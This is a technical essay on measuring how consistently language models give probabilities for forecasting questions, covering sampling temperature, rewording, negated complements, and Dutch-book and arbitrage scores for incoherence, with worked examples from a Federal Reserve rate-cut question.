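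Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't replace repeated sampling. Each wording then gives nearly the same answer every time, but the tester is comparing one arbitrary reasoning chain with another. Suppose that with sampling on, the first wording leads the model to open with inflation in 51% of runs, where it answers 0.62, and with unemployment in 49%, where it answers 0.50. The second wording reverses the two percentages. The average answers are 0.561 and 0.559, so the wording has almost no effect. At temperature 0, each wording always produces its more common opening, so the answers are 0.62 and 0.50, a difference of 0.12 caused by a two-point shift in how often each opening appears.

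### What rewording the event does

Filbry and colleagues ran the test closest to the one described here. To find out whether models' probabilities depend on the event or on how it is described, they took questions from ForecastBench, a public collection of forecasting questions, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B for a single number between 0 and 1. They used ten reworded pairs, ten pairs of complements, and ten series of thresholds, in which a lower threshold must be at least as likely to be met as a higher one. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the models' estimates failed the test in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and test.

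That failure rate does not measure how much the wording matters. The models ran at temperature 0.7, and Filbry and colleagues counted any difference as a failure, reasoning that a bettor could turn even a tiny inconsistency into an arbitrarily large loss by raising the stakes. But a model that answers 0.60 in half its runs and 0.65 in the other half will give two different numbers half the time when it gets the identical question twice. It would fail about five of the ten rewording tests even if the wording had no effect. Asking each question twice in the same words would give the failure rate to subtract. The faulty pairs also count against the models unfairly, though not in every case. Striking down a rule normally blocks it too, so "strike down" should be no more likely than "block", but Gemini gave 35% for "strike down" and 30% for "block", and Gemma gave 70% and 60%.

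Filbry and colleagues then put the related questions in the same chat, one after another, so that the model could see its earlier answers. Across all three tests, failures fell to 10% of the 30 scenarios for Gemini and to a single scenario for Gemma. They conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation that would keep separate chats consistent. For rewordings, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model can pass by copying its previous number. Copying also passes the threshold test, since equal probabilities do not break the rule, and only the complement test requires any arithmetic.

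### What rewording the request does

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) kept the description of each event the same and changed the instructions around it. They put 100 ForecastBench questions to four models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) at temperature 0. A plain control prompt asked for a percentage, and 37 other prompts added to it or modified it. Some made small changes, such as telling the model to repeat the question before answering. Others prescribed a method, such as starting from the historical frequency of similar events.

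The average forecast hardly moved, from 0.453 with the control prompt to between 0.427 and 0.479 with the others. Only two prompts changed accuracy by more than chance would explain, and both made the forecasts worse. A prompt that encouraged Bayesian reasoning raised the Brier score by 0.030, and one that told the model to propose, evaluate and select raised it by 0.033. A second study, which added combined prompts and two early reasoning models, also found no prompt that reliably improved accuracy.

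These averages cannot show whether individual forecasts were stable. If a prompt raises half the forecasts by 0.10 and lowers the other half by 0.10, the mean does not change. Another measure suggests that some changes did cancel out in this way. The average distance of the forecasts from 0.5 was 0.134 for the control, and ranged from 0.119 with a warning against anchoring (sticking too closely to an initial number) to 0.199 with the Bayesian prompt. The Bayesian prompt thus moved forecasts away from 0.5 in both directions while changing the mean by only 0.023. It also called for a different way of thinking, so it was not strictly a paraphrase. The two prompts closest to simple rewordings, which had the model repeat or reread the question, gave average distances of 0.138 and 0.133, almost the same as the control.

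Xia and colleagues tested how rewording the instructions changed 11 models' confidence in their own answers to factual questions. They kept the questions fixed and the temperature at 0, and reworded the instruction to answer separately from the instruction to state a confidence. Their robustness score is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence over rewordings, averaged over questions. For written confidence, the score was 0.986 when they reworded only the instruction to answer, as in "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and 0.913 when they reworded the instruction to state a confidence. The average standard deviation was therefore about six times as large in the second case (0.087 compared with 0.014).

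Some of the seven versions of the confidence request asked for a number on a different scale (0 to 1, 0% to 100%, or 0 to 10) or replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty". The answers to these tended to agree with one another. Two other versions made the model choose from 13 expressions between "Almost No Chance" and "Almost Certain", which the researchers converted to numbers. These answers agreed less well with the rest. Agreement was worst for models with up to 32 billion parameters, especially when the expressions came as a multiple-choice list. The conversion itself must cause some of the disagreement, because "Almost Certain" became 0.95 and a model that writes 1.00 when it can choose any number has no equivalent expression to choose.

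The figure of 0.014 for the answer instruction also somewhat understates the effect of rewording. Xia and colleagues calculated it only over rewordings that did not change the answer's meaning. On PopQA, one of their four sets of questions, that was 64% of rewordings, and the other 36% changed the answer as well. An average this low can also hide extreme cases. One model with 123 billion parameters correctly named titanium under all ten versions of the answer instruction, but stated a confidence of 1.00 under five and 0.00 under the other five.

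Steadiness under rewording is not always a good sign. Xia and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and compared the confidence that models stated in each. Confidence differed between answers with different meanings by only 0.03 to 0.08 more than it did between equivalent answers, depending on the set of questions. If a model's stated confidence barely changes with the answer, it will also stay steady when the instructions change. A forecasting test needs a similar check, such as a version of the prompt with a much weaker jobs report, to confirm that the probability moves when it should.

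### What the order of the evidence does

Dixon gave two small OpenAI models evidence and asked them about a set of possible states. In Dixon's illustration, the states are that a patient needs urgent care or routine care. The experiments used financial text and simulated cases with known exact probabilities. Dixon used paraphrases, reorderings and irrelevant additions to test whether the result stayed the same when the evidence was the same, and omissions and contradictions to test whether it changed when the evidence changed.

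The estimates changed when the evidence was altered and were largely stable under paraphrase, but they also depended on the order of the evidence. Exact updating gives the same result in any order, so the models cannot have been doing it reliably. The bond-buying software's forecast could therefore change if a search tool returned the same news articles in a different order. Always using one order would make the forecasts look steadier, but it would not make that order the right one.

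### Why the findings differ

The studies changed different parts of the prompt. Swapping numbers for verbal expressions changes the answers a model can give, so it unsurprisingly moved confidence more than replacing "answer the question" with a near-synonym did. Rewording the event can instead change which facts the model uses. For example, "four figures" and "1,000 deaths" describe the same threshold, but they probably occur in different kinds of text.

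The variation also depends on how confidence is measured. With the same ten answer instructions, Xia and colleagues also had each model judge whether its answer was true and took the token probability of "True". The average standard deviation of this probability was about 0.06, four times that of the written confidence. A model can write 0.95 almost every time even when its token probabilities shift.

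Dixon's readout removes some of this variation by adding up the probabilities of phrases that express the same state. In Dixon's example, "urgent review" has a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15 under one wording of the prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 under another. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for the urgent state is 0.60 both times. A further step, fitted on separate cases, converts these totals into probabilities of the states. This partly answers Keeling and Street's worry about what to do with tokens such as "probably", because the researcher decides in advance which state each phrase expresses and tests the result against known probabilities.

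Renormalisation can also magnify the effect of a rewording. Dixon proves that if the phrases counted as answers have a total probability of at least m under both wordings, and the rewording changes the distribution over all replies by a total variation of d, the renormalised probabilities can change by at most 2d/m. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.48 and "no" has 0.32, and a rewording moves 0.01 from "yes" to "no". The renormalised probability of "yes" falls from 0.60 to 0.5875. If "yes" has only 0.12 and "no" 0.08, the same shift lowers it from 0.60 to 0.55. A tester who uses token probabilities should therefore check the total probability of the two answers under every wording, because if it is small, the spread may come mostly from dividing by it.

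The remaining difference is whether the model can work out the answer from the prompt. Filbry and colleagues also gave models problems about invented proteins. The prompt listed each protein's statistical properties and the result of a measurement, so Bayes' rule gave an exact probability for each candidate. In one problem with four candidates, the correct probability for the most likely candidate was 0.967. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 with its reasoning mode off and 0.967 with it on. But with reasoning on, the same model gave 20% and 10% for the two versions of the India–Pakistan question.

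Filbry and colleagues did not reword the protein problems, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a correct calculation gives the same result however the problem is phrased, so wording should have little effect on a model that can carry it out. No such calculation can determine whether the Federal Reserve will cut rates in December. The estimate depends on which facts the model uses and how much weight it gives them, and wording can affect both. Dixon's prompts also supplied the evidence, which may partly explain why paraphrasing them had so little effect. A direct test would give a model the same reworded questions with and without a fixed set of documents and compare the paraphrase spreads.

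## Asking for the opposite outcome

A model can give the same probability of a rate cut in every run and under every wording, and still contradict itself when asked for the probability of no cut. Testing for this requires asking about the complement, which is easy to word incorrectly. An incorrect complement can make a consistent model look inconsistent or hide a real contradiction.

### Writing the complement

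A common mistake is to ask about the opposite action. "Will the Federal Reserve raise its policy rate at its December meeting?" is not the negation of the question about a cut, because the bank can also leave the rate unchanged. If a model gives 0.62 for a cut and 0.03 for a rise, the total of 0.65 is not an error, because the other 0.35 is for an unchanged rate. Answers of 0.62 and 0.38 would seem to pass because they add up to 1, but they would leave no probability for an unchanged rate.

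The base question depends on the upper end of the bank's target range, so a correct complement is "Will the upper end of the target range be the same or higher after the December meeting?"

Thresholds, deadlines and words such as "any" need the same care. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) pairs "Will over half of the US Senate be women in 2035?" with a question about "less than or equal to half". The Senate has 100 seats, so without "or equal to" neither question would cover a Senate with exactly 50 women. Another pair asks whether "any person" preserved by freezing for more than a year will be revived before 2200, and whether "no person" will. Adding "not" to the first question would instead ask whether any such person will not be revived. If one person is revived and another is not, the answer to both versions is yes. With deadlines,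 the complement of "by the end of December" includes the event never happening, so "after December" is too narrow.

The tester also has to decide what happens if the question becomes void. If the bank cancels its December meeting, it neither cuts the rate there nor holds or raises it. Both questions might then resolve as no, and the two probabilities should total 1 minus the chance of a cancellation. That chance is tiny for a central bank but may not be for a football match or a court hearing. The tester can either state that a cancellation counts as "no cut" or add "assuming the meeting takes place" to both questions. If only one question includes that condition, correct probabilities won't total 1. Suppose a match has a 10% chance of being called off, and the home team would win 60% of the time if it went ahead. The probability of a home win, assuming the match takes place, is 0.60. The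 probability of no home win, counting a cancellation, is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46. Both are correct, but they total 1.06.

The list of outcomes used to check paraphrases also works here, except that exactly one of the two questions must resolve as yes in every case.

### Computing the gap

As in the other tests, the tester asks the two questions in separate sessions. The background information should be identical, even if it seems to favour one side, except for any number whose meaning depends on the question. "Forecasters say 60%" could be read as the probability of a cut under one question and of no cut under the other, so the prompt should say "forecasters put the probability of a cut at 60%". Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, faced this problem because they study simulated groups of agents that see each other's probabilities for a claim. When they replace a claim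 with its opposite, they also replace every displayed probability p with 1 − p, but leave the factual evidence unchanged.

If M(A) and M(not-A) are the average answers over several runs, the negation gap is

G = M(A) + M(not-A) − 1

With 0.62 for a cut and 0.48 for no cut, G is +0.10. Someone who bought both bets at those prices would pay $1.10 for a certain return of $1, losing $0.10. If G were −0.10, they would lose the same amount by selling both bets.

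Over a set of questions, it is worth reporting both the average of G and the average of its absolute size, |G|. Gaps of +0.10, +0.06, −0.08, +0.12 and −0.10 average only +0.02, although the typical gap is 0.09. The signed average shows whether the model leans in one direction, and the absolute average shows how far a pair of answers is from adding up. (The absolute average also includes run noise, which can't cancel once the signs are gone.)

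### How to word the negation

The smallest change is to add "not", as in "What is the probability that the Federal Reserve will not cut its policy rate?" The original and the new question then differ only in the negation. Adding "not" to a yes-or-no question is riskier. "Will the Federal Reserve not cut its rate?" can sound as if the person asking expects a cut and wants agreement, so a "yes" could mean either outcome. For this reason, Li and colleagues asked "Is it true that the label is not X?" instead of "Is the label not X?"

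Models can be much less accurate when a question is phrased negatively. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models premises such as "Savir must be at the party" and asked whether a conclusion followed, such as that Savir would probably be there. Accuracy was between 67.6% and 71.4% for all five positive forms of the question, such as "Is it true that" and "Does it follow that". It fell to 58.4% for "Is it false that", 56.5% for "Is it not probable that" and 29.2% for "Does it not follow that".

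Hasan and colleagues also asked the same questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and with "not correct" or "not valid". Accuracy was 52.3% with the prefixes and 33.6% with "not". Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 23.5% of the questions with prefixes and 84.5% of those with "not". It may have treated "Is it not correct that..." as a request for agreement, in which case many of its supposed errors were reasonable answers to an ambiguous question. Asking for a number removes this ambiguity, because "the probability that the Federal Reserve will not cut" has only one reading. Hasan and colleagues turned off reasoning wherever they could, so models that reason first may do better.

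The question "Is it false that the Federal Reserve will cut its policy rate?" puts the negation before the description of the event and leaves the description unchanged. This wording is useful when "not" is hard to place, as in the question about frozen people. It works less well when the event is already negative. "Is it false that the talks will fail?" contains a double negative, which a model may misinterpret.

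A positively worded opposite contains no negation, as in "What is the probability that the Federal Reserve will leave its policy rate unchanged or raise it?" A model can't get this wrong by missing the word "not", but the question now names two other events, which may lead the model to consider different facts. Support theory, a psychological account of how people judge probability, predicts that spelling out the alternatives makes them seem more likely than a plain "not" does. Li and colleagues found the reverse in both systems they tested. Their questions had three possible labels, and "the label is either Y or Z" received a lower probability than "the label is not X", by an average of 0.050 for the decision model Jev and 0.063 for Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities.

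### How large the gap is

Fluri and colleagues ran an early test on real forecasting questions. They paired 175 questions from Autocast, a public collection, with their negations and gave them to the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with an example of how to reason before answering. At temperature 0, they ran each question three times and used the median. The probabilities for a question and its negation should sum to 1, but the sum was off by an average of 0.34 for GPT-3.5 and 0.10 for GPT-4. It was off by more than 0.2 for 52.6% of pairs with GPT-3.5 and 10.9% with GPT-4.

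Fluri and colleagues also wrote three paraphrases of each of 104 questions and measured the largest difference between any two of the four answers. It averaged 0.21 for GPT-3.5 and 0.13 for GPT-4. These figures can't be compared directly with the negation gaps, because the largest difference among four answers tends to be bigger than the difference between two. If the answers are roughly normally distributed, two wordings differ on average by just over half as much, or about 0.12 for GPT-3.5 and 0.07 for GPT-4. On that basis, negation caused more disagreement than rewording did in both models, especially in GPT-3.5. Randomness explains only part of the disagreement between paraphrases. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same question four times, the largest difference was above 0.2 for 6% of questions, compared with 30.8% for the paraphrases.

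The models were then told to write down the opposite question first and make sure the two probabilities added up to 1. The share of GPT-4's pairs with a gap above 0.2 fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But its answers to paraphrases became less consistent, with large differences on 17.3% of questions, up from 12.5%. An instruction that reduces one kind of inconsistency may therefore not reduce another.

Both models are long out of date, but other models have the same problem. Li and colleagues asked about 480 pairs, each made up of a statement and its negation, based on 160 short texts. The average absolute gap was 0.064 for Jev. For Qwen3.8-27B, it was 0.293 for token probabilities and 0.122 for the probabilities the model wrote down.

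Li and colleagues checked several things that could make this comparison unfair to Qwen. Jev's run noise alone would produce a gap of only about 0.013. A system that answers near 0 or 1 has little room for a small inconsistency, so they also compared the two systems on 253 pairs where both gave the original statement a similar probability. On those pairs, Jev's gap was 0.028 and the gap for Qwen's token probabilities was 0.257. Two of the six labels, "contradiction" and "negative", were already negative, so adding "not" made a double negative. Without those labels, Jev's gap was 0.057 and Qwen's was 0.385, so double negatives do not explain Qwen's poor result.

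Qwen's written probabilities had a gap above 0.1 in fewer pairs than Jev's (11.9% compared with 19.0%), but those gaps were much larger. Qwen mostly wrote 0.95 or 0.05, so the two probabilities in a pair tended to sum either to 1 or to something far from it. In 57 pairs, both probabilities were above 0.5 or both were below it.

The study did not include a paraphrase control for the original statements, so some of Jev's negation gap may be ordinary sensitivity to wording. Jev's probabilities for two descriptions of the complement, "not X" and "either Y or Z", differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as its negation gap. Li and colleagues also ran Qwen without its reasoning mode, and they cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for complementary events added up to almost exactly 1. A large gap in one model with one readout is therefore weak evidence about other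 models or readouts.

### What the sign of the gap means

A positive average gap means that a model tends to give a high probability to whichever outcome it is asked about, whether that is a cut or no cut. A negative average gap means that it leans towards "no". Qwen's token probabilities are an extreme case, favouring "no" for both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. For the label "entailment", the average probability was 0.11 that it applied and 0.42 that it did not.

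Whether the two answers add up to more or less than 100 does not show which one is wrong, which makes some results hard to interpret. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 16 models 60 everyday scenarios and asked for the probability, from 0 to 100, of a good outcome ("passes the exam") and, separately, of its opposite ("does not pass the exam"). For 14 models, the two answers added up to more than 100, by 4.2 to 16.6 points on average. The total fell short of 100 by 5.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cho and Koshiyama call the 14 models optimistic and the other two pessimistic.

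But their score is the probability of success minus (100 minus the probability of failure), which is the negation gap in points. Swapping success and failure doesn't change it, so a model that overstates every chance of failure by 10 points gets +10, as does one that overstates every chance of success by 10. A model that gives 80 for success and 20 for failure when 60 and 40 would be right is optimistic, but it scores 0.

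Cho and Koshiyama also compare the average estimates for success and for failure with 50, to see whether models overestimate either one. This comparison can reveal optimism only if success has a 50% chance on average in their scenarios, and nobody knows the true chances. Their results are better evidence that most models tend to endorse whichever statement they are given.

The lean also varies within a model family. In Cho and Koshiyama's test, the chat version of Qwen3-4B had an average gap of −15.5 points, while the version without chat training had +0.4 points. Imel and Qi tested another chat version of Qwen3-4B on 2,304 situations from their simulations, and its paired answers totalled 1.18 on average, a gap of +0.18. The form of the question can affect the lean too. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), models leaned towards "no" on plain yes/no questions in all 48 combinations of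 model and language, but negative questions reversed the lean in 19 of them. A tester should therefore measure the sign of the gap again after changing the model version, the readout or the type of question.

### Why the two answers may not add up

One possible cause is that the model fails to process "not" and answers the original question. Suppose its probability for the event is p, and it ignores "not" in a share f of the runs. Its average answer for the complement is then (1 − f)(1 − p) + fp, and the gap is

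G = p + (1 − f)(1 − p) + fp − 1 = f(2p − 1)

The gap is positive for likely events, negative for unlikely ones, and zero at p = 0.5. If the model ignores "not" in a fifth of runs, the gap is +0.16 for an event with a probability of 0.9 and −0.16 for one with a probability of 0.1. Over a balanced set of questions, these gaps average to zero, so the signed average can hide the problem completely.

When Fluri and colleagues read GPT-3.5's replies, they found that many of the largest inconsistencies between its estimates for an event and its negation came from the model overlooking "not" or misreading the question as one about the opposite event. Sometimes it reasoned correctly about the negated question but then gave the probability of the original event as its final answer. They found no such problem in GPT-4.

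Newer models can still fail at negation in other tasks. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions that models had answered correctly and negated them, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any city but Madrid would be correct. Depending on the model, the answer changed in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. In the rest, the model repeated its original answer, which was now wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%.

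Models were more likely to repeat their original answer when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues traced this to how the models produce an alternative. In the open models whose internal activity they could examine, "not" weakened the parts of the network that retrieve the original answer and strengthened a default alternative of the same type, such as Paris for capital cities. If the original answer had strong support, the weakening was too small to change the answer. In Gemma 3 12B, one component's attention to the words that identify the answer (such as "Spain") fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when negation worked, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. The models were also especially likely to repeat an answer that was already their default alternative.

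These results may not carry over to forecasts. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question that a person might take for a typo. It also requires the model to come up with a different answer, whereas forecasting the opposite outcome requires only a different number. But if confidence has the same effect on forecasts, f will be larger for events with probabilities near 0 or 1, which are also the events for which ignoring "not" creates the largest gap.

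Another possible cause is that the model tends to agree with whatever statement it is given. Suppose it adds a fixed amount b to the probability of any statement it is asked about. Its answers are then p + b and 1 − p + b, which add up to 1 + 2b, so the gap is 2b whatever the value of p. The gap has to shrink when p is close to 0 or 1, because probabilities can't go beyond those limits. If b is negative, the model leans towards "no".

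Negated questions can expose a model's preference for answering "yes" or "no", but that preference can exist without them. Hasan and colleagues included conclusions that did not follow from the premises, so the right answer to a positively worded question was sometimes no. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 99.7% of the positive questions whose answer was yes and on 3.0% of those whose answer was no, because it answered "yes" almost every time. Across the 29 models, performance on positive questions alone was closely correlated with performance on the whole test (r = 0.90).

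A model may also consider different evidence for each question. It might start with the weak jobs report when asked about a cut, and with stubborn inflation when asked about no cut. Each probability might fairly summarize the evidence in its own reasoning chain, but the two would still add up to more than 1. A model that starts by looking for reasons to doubt whatever it is asked about would give probabilities that add up to less than 1.

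Cho and Koshiyama's control questions stated the relevant frequency in the scenario, for instance an acceptance rate of 25%. Every model reported it correctly and the average gap was 0.00, so the models could evidently handle the negation when the number was in the prompt. The gap appeared only when they had to form an estimate themselves, which suggests that a tendency to agree, or drawing on different evidence for each wording, matters more for these models than failure to process "not".

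A general pull towards 0.5 cannot explain a negation gap. In the Bayesian Sampler that Zhu and Griffiths used, the pull raises the smaller probability by as much as it lowers the larger, so the average answers still add up to 1.

### Telling the causes apart

The three causes produce different patterns, so a tester can separate them by varying the questions. The set should include both likely and unlikely events, each with one complement that uses "not" and one that is worded positively. The tester should also supply the same evidence when asking about an event and its complements, for example by having the model list reasons for and against a cut in a separate session, then pasting that list into every prompt. The numbers in the table assume that the model ignores "not" in a fifth of runs, or that it adds 0.05 to the probability of every statement.

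| Cause | Gap for a likely event (0.9) | Gap for an unlikely event (0.1) | With a positively worded opposite | With the same evidence on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring "not" | +0.16 | −0.16 | Disappears | Remains |
| Agreeing with the wording | +0.10 | +0.10 | Remains | Remains |
| Recalling different evidence | Either sign | Either sign | Remains | Shrinks |

The last column is the least certain. Listing evidence may make the model surer of its answer and so less likely to simply agree with the question, which would also shrink the gap. Reading some of the reasoning chains will show whether the two questions led the model to different facts.

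Published results already cover parts of this table. Ignoring "not" doesn't explain Jev's gaps, because they would then be largest where Jev was most confident. The average absolute gap was 0.142 where Jev's probability for the original statement was within 0.2 of 0.5, and 0.018 where it was at least 0.4 away from 0.5. Ignoring "not" doesn't explain Qwen's token probabilities either, because the pairs' sums fell further short of 1 with "either Y or Z" (by 0.327 on average) than with "not" (0.264).

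Imel and Qi also removed both the negation and the differences in evidence. They invented 24 small worlds with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a red token or a blue one, described each outcome positively, and gave the models the same facts for both. All three models they tested, each with three or four billion parameters, still gave pairs of probabilities that did not add up to 1. The gap was two to ten times as large as the change from an ordinary paraphrase. A model has little to recall about invented tokens, so the most likely of the three causes is that the models tend to agree with the wording. But the prompts also contained several probabilities from other agents, which gave these small models more ways to make a mistake.

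When an event has more than two possible outcomes, a tester can also find out whether the inflated probabilities are those of the original statements or those of their negations. Exactly one of Li and colleagues' three labels applied to each text, so the probabilities of the three labels should have averaged 1/3, and those of their negations 2/3, whichever label was correct. Jev's average was 0.047 too high for "the label is X" and 0.007 too high for "the label is not X". Qwen's written probabilities were on average 0.009 and 0.046 too high, respectively. Both systems had an average gap of +0.054, but Jev's came mostly from the original statements and Qwen's mostly from the negated ones.

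The question about a rate rise made a poor complement, but it is useful for this purpose. In separate sessions, the tester can ask for the probability of a cut, an unchanged rate and a rise, and repeat this for many meetings. If the three add up to 1.14 on average, as Jev's did for its three labels, the model is overstating each outcome by nearly 0.05 on average. It would then have a positive negation gap of about that size even if it handled "not" perfectly.

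## Scoring how far two answers disagree

The negation gap is easy to compute, but it can be the same size for a minor contradiction and a serious one. Suppose a model gives 0.50 for an event and 0.60 for its complement, then 0.89 and 0.01 for a second event and its complement. The totals are 1.10 and 0.90, so both gaps have a size of 0.10. The model's answers put the chance that the first event does not happen at 0.50 or 0.60, and the chance that the second does not happen at 0.11 or 0.01. An insurer that pays out when the second event does not happen would expect eleven times as many claims if it used 0.11 instead of 0.01.

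Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, raise this objection to the scores Fluri and colleagues used. Comparing odds shows the difference between the two pairs. A probability of q that an event won't happen implies a probability of 1 − q that it will, so the 0.50/0.60 pair puts the event at both 0.50 and 0.40, and the odds differ by a factor of 1.5. The 0.89/0.01 pair puts it at both 0.89 and 0.99, and the odds differ by a factor of 12.

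### Dutch books and de Finetti's theorem

The better scores are based on Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an event happens, and the model will buy or sell any ticket at a price equal to its stated probability. If the model gives 0.62 for an interest rate cut and 0.48 for no cut, a trader can sell it both tickets for $1.10, pay out $1 whether or not the bank cuts rates, and keep $0.10.

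In 1937, Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists whenever a set of stated probabilities violates the probability axioms. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states the theorem as an equivalence: no Dutch book exists against a set of stated probabilities if and only if some probability distribution over the possible outcomes produces all of them. The "if" direction is easy to prove. If such a distribution exists, every ticket's price equals its expected payout under it, so any combination of bets has an expected profit of zero. A combination that won in every outcome would have a positive expected profit, so none can exist.

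The other half is that incoherent answers always allow a Dutch book, even when no two of them conflict. Suppose a model gives 0.50 for a cut, 0.40 for an unchanged rate and 0.20 for a rise. No two of these total more than 1, so comparing them in pairs reveals no conflict. But all three total 1.10, so a trader who sells the model all three tickets makes $0.10. Andrews points out that if a set of answers allows no Dutch book, those answers will pass any other test of coherence. He also advises giving the model one role for the whole set of questions, since it isn't clear that a model playing an optimist and then a pessimist should give matching probabilities.

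It is less clear what a Dutch book proves about the person who accepts the bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the argument goes back to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing, and philosophers have disagreed ever since about what he meant to show and whether any version is sound.

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) considers a model trained on text from two equally common groups of authors, one that asserts a claim and one that denies it. Suppose 60% of the asserting texts are formal and 60% of the denying texts are casual. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.60 in formal contexts and 0.40 in casual ones. Both numbers are right as predictions of text, because style is evidence of which group wrote it. But a user's style is no evidence about the claim, and a trader who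 buys a bet on the claim at 0.40 and sells it at 0.60 profits whether or not the claim is true. Dragonevskiy concludes that the fault comes from a mismatch between what training rewards and what users need, and that more data would not remove it. On this view, a Dutch book shows that people can't rely on the model's probabilities, even if the model has made no error in predicting text.

A trader can multiply any guaranteed profit by betting more, so a score based on that profit has to limit the bets. Paleka and colleagues do this by letting the prices move, and another method caps the number of tickets.

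### Letting the prices move

Paleka and colleagues suppose that the trader faces a logarithmic market maker, an automatic dealer based on a scheme by the economist Robin Hanson. Anyone who moves the dealer's price for an event from p to r receives log(r/p) dollars if the event happens and log((1 − r)/(1 − p)) dollars if it does not. The logarithms are natural, and a negative amount is a loss. Each further move in the same direction gains less if the outcome goes that way and loses more if it does not, so the guaranteed profit has a limit.

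Let p be the stated probability of a cut and q that of no cut. The trader moves the price of a cut to r and the price of no cut to 1 − r, since prices that still didn't add up to 1 would leave profit uncollected. The total profit is

log(r / p) + log(r / (1 − q)) if the bank cuts,

log((1 − r) / (1 − p)) + log((1 − r) / q) if it does not.

A higher r increases the profit from a cut and reduces the profit from no cut. The guaranteed profit is the smaller of the two, so it is largest where they are equal:

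r² / (p(1 − q)) = (1 − r)² / ((1 − p)q)

Taking square roots gives

r / (1 − r) = √[ p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q ]

On the right, p/(1 − p) is the odds of a cut according to the question about a cut, and (1 − q)/q is the odds implied by the question about no cut. The logarithm of the square root of a product is the average of the two logarithms. The consistent price r is therefore the average of the two answers in log-odds. Solving for r and putting it back into either profit gives the arbitrage score:

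V = −2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

For 0.50 and 0.60, the two square roots are 0.447 and 0.548. They add up to 0.995, so V = 0.010. For 0.89 and 0.01, the square roots are 0.939 and 0.033, which add up to 0.972, so V = 0.057. The gap is the same size in both cases, but the second score is more than five times as large.

The rate-cut answers, 0.62 for a cut and 0.48 for no cut, also score 0.010, with a consistent price of 0.571 for a cut. The trader makes about $0.01 whether or not the bank cuts. If it cuts, the trader loses $0.083 on the price of a cut and gains $0.093 on the price of no cut. If it does not, the trader gains $0.122 on the price of a cut and loses $0.112 on the price of no cut.

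When the gap G is small, and m is the average of p and 1 − q, the formula is close to

V ≈ G² / (4m(1 − m))

Halving the gap cuts the score V to about a quarter, so slight disagreements add little to it. In the middle of the scale, 4m(1 − m) is close to 1, so V is nearly the squared gap. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) uses a squared error for negation, which is simpler but, unlike V, does not give the same gap a higher score near 0 or 1.

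The score for two wordings follows by replacing 1 − q, the probability of a cut implied by the question about no cut, with the stated probability p′ under the other wording:

V = −2 log( √(pp′) + √((1 − p)(1 − p′)) )

The same formula applies to two runs of the identical question. Answers of 0.62 and 0.55 score 0.005. The 3% and 10% that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave for the two versions of the India–Pakistan question also differ by 0.07, but they score 0.022. With K wordings, the consistent price is again the average in log-odds, and the score is −K times the logarithm of (geometric mean of the probabilities + geometric mean of 1 minus each probability). The score adds up profits over K markets, so it is comparable only between sets with the same number of wordings.

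Answers of exactly 0 or 1 can make the score infinite. If the model gives a cut a probability of 1, the consistent price is 1 whatever probability it gives no cut, unless that is also 1, in which case the score is infinite. The tester can limit all answers to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999, but should report the limits because they determine the scores of the worst contradictions.

### Comparing the gap with sampling error

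The frequentist score of Paleka and colleagues borrows from significance testing. It starts from an imaginary forecaster who has a perfect simulator of the world, runs it n times for each question and reports the share of runs in which the event happens. Even this forecaster's answers won't match exactly, because each question gets its own simulations. If an event's true probability is T, the share has a variance of T(1 − T)/n. The gap between an event and its complement combines two such errors, so their variances add. The true probabilities are unknown, so the score uses the stated ones:

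v = |p + q − 1| / √( p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001 )

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when each answer is 0 or 1. For two wordings, the numerator is |p − p′|, and p′ replaces q in the denominator. A pair fails if v is above 0.129, which is 2.58 × 0.05. In a normal distribution, 99% of values lie within 2.58 standard deviations of the mean, and 0.05 is 1/√n for n = 400.

Paleka and colleagues chose the value of 400 to make the test about as strict as their arbitrage threshold, rather than measuring it, and left estimating each forecaster's own variance to later work. At a probability of 0.5, this value allows a standard deviation of 0.025 per answer, which is less than the 0.04 that Cao and colleagues found between runs of AuditForecast. A forecaster that noisy would fail some checks through noise alone.

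For small gaps, V is about half the square of v, so the two scores rank pairs in nearly the same order. Their averages differ more, because squaring gives a few large contradictions much more weight.

### Capping the bets

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, keep the prices fixed and limit the trader to one ticket in total, bought or sold, which may be split among events. Suppose the model has stated probabilities p₁ to pₙ for n events. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not, and let bᵢ be the number of tickets on event i, negative for sales. The score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee:

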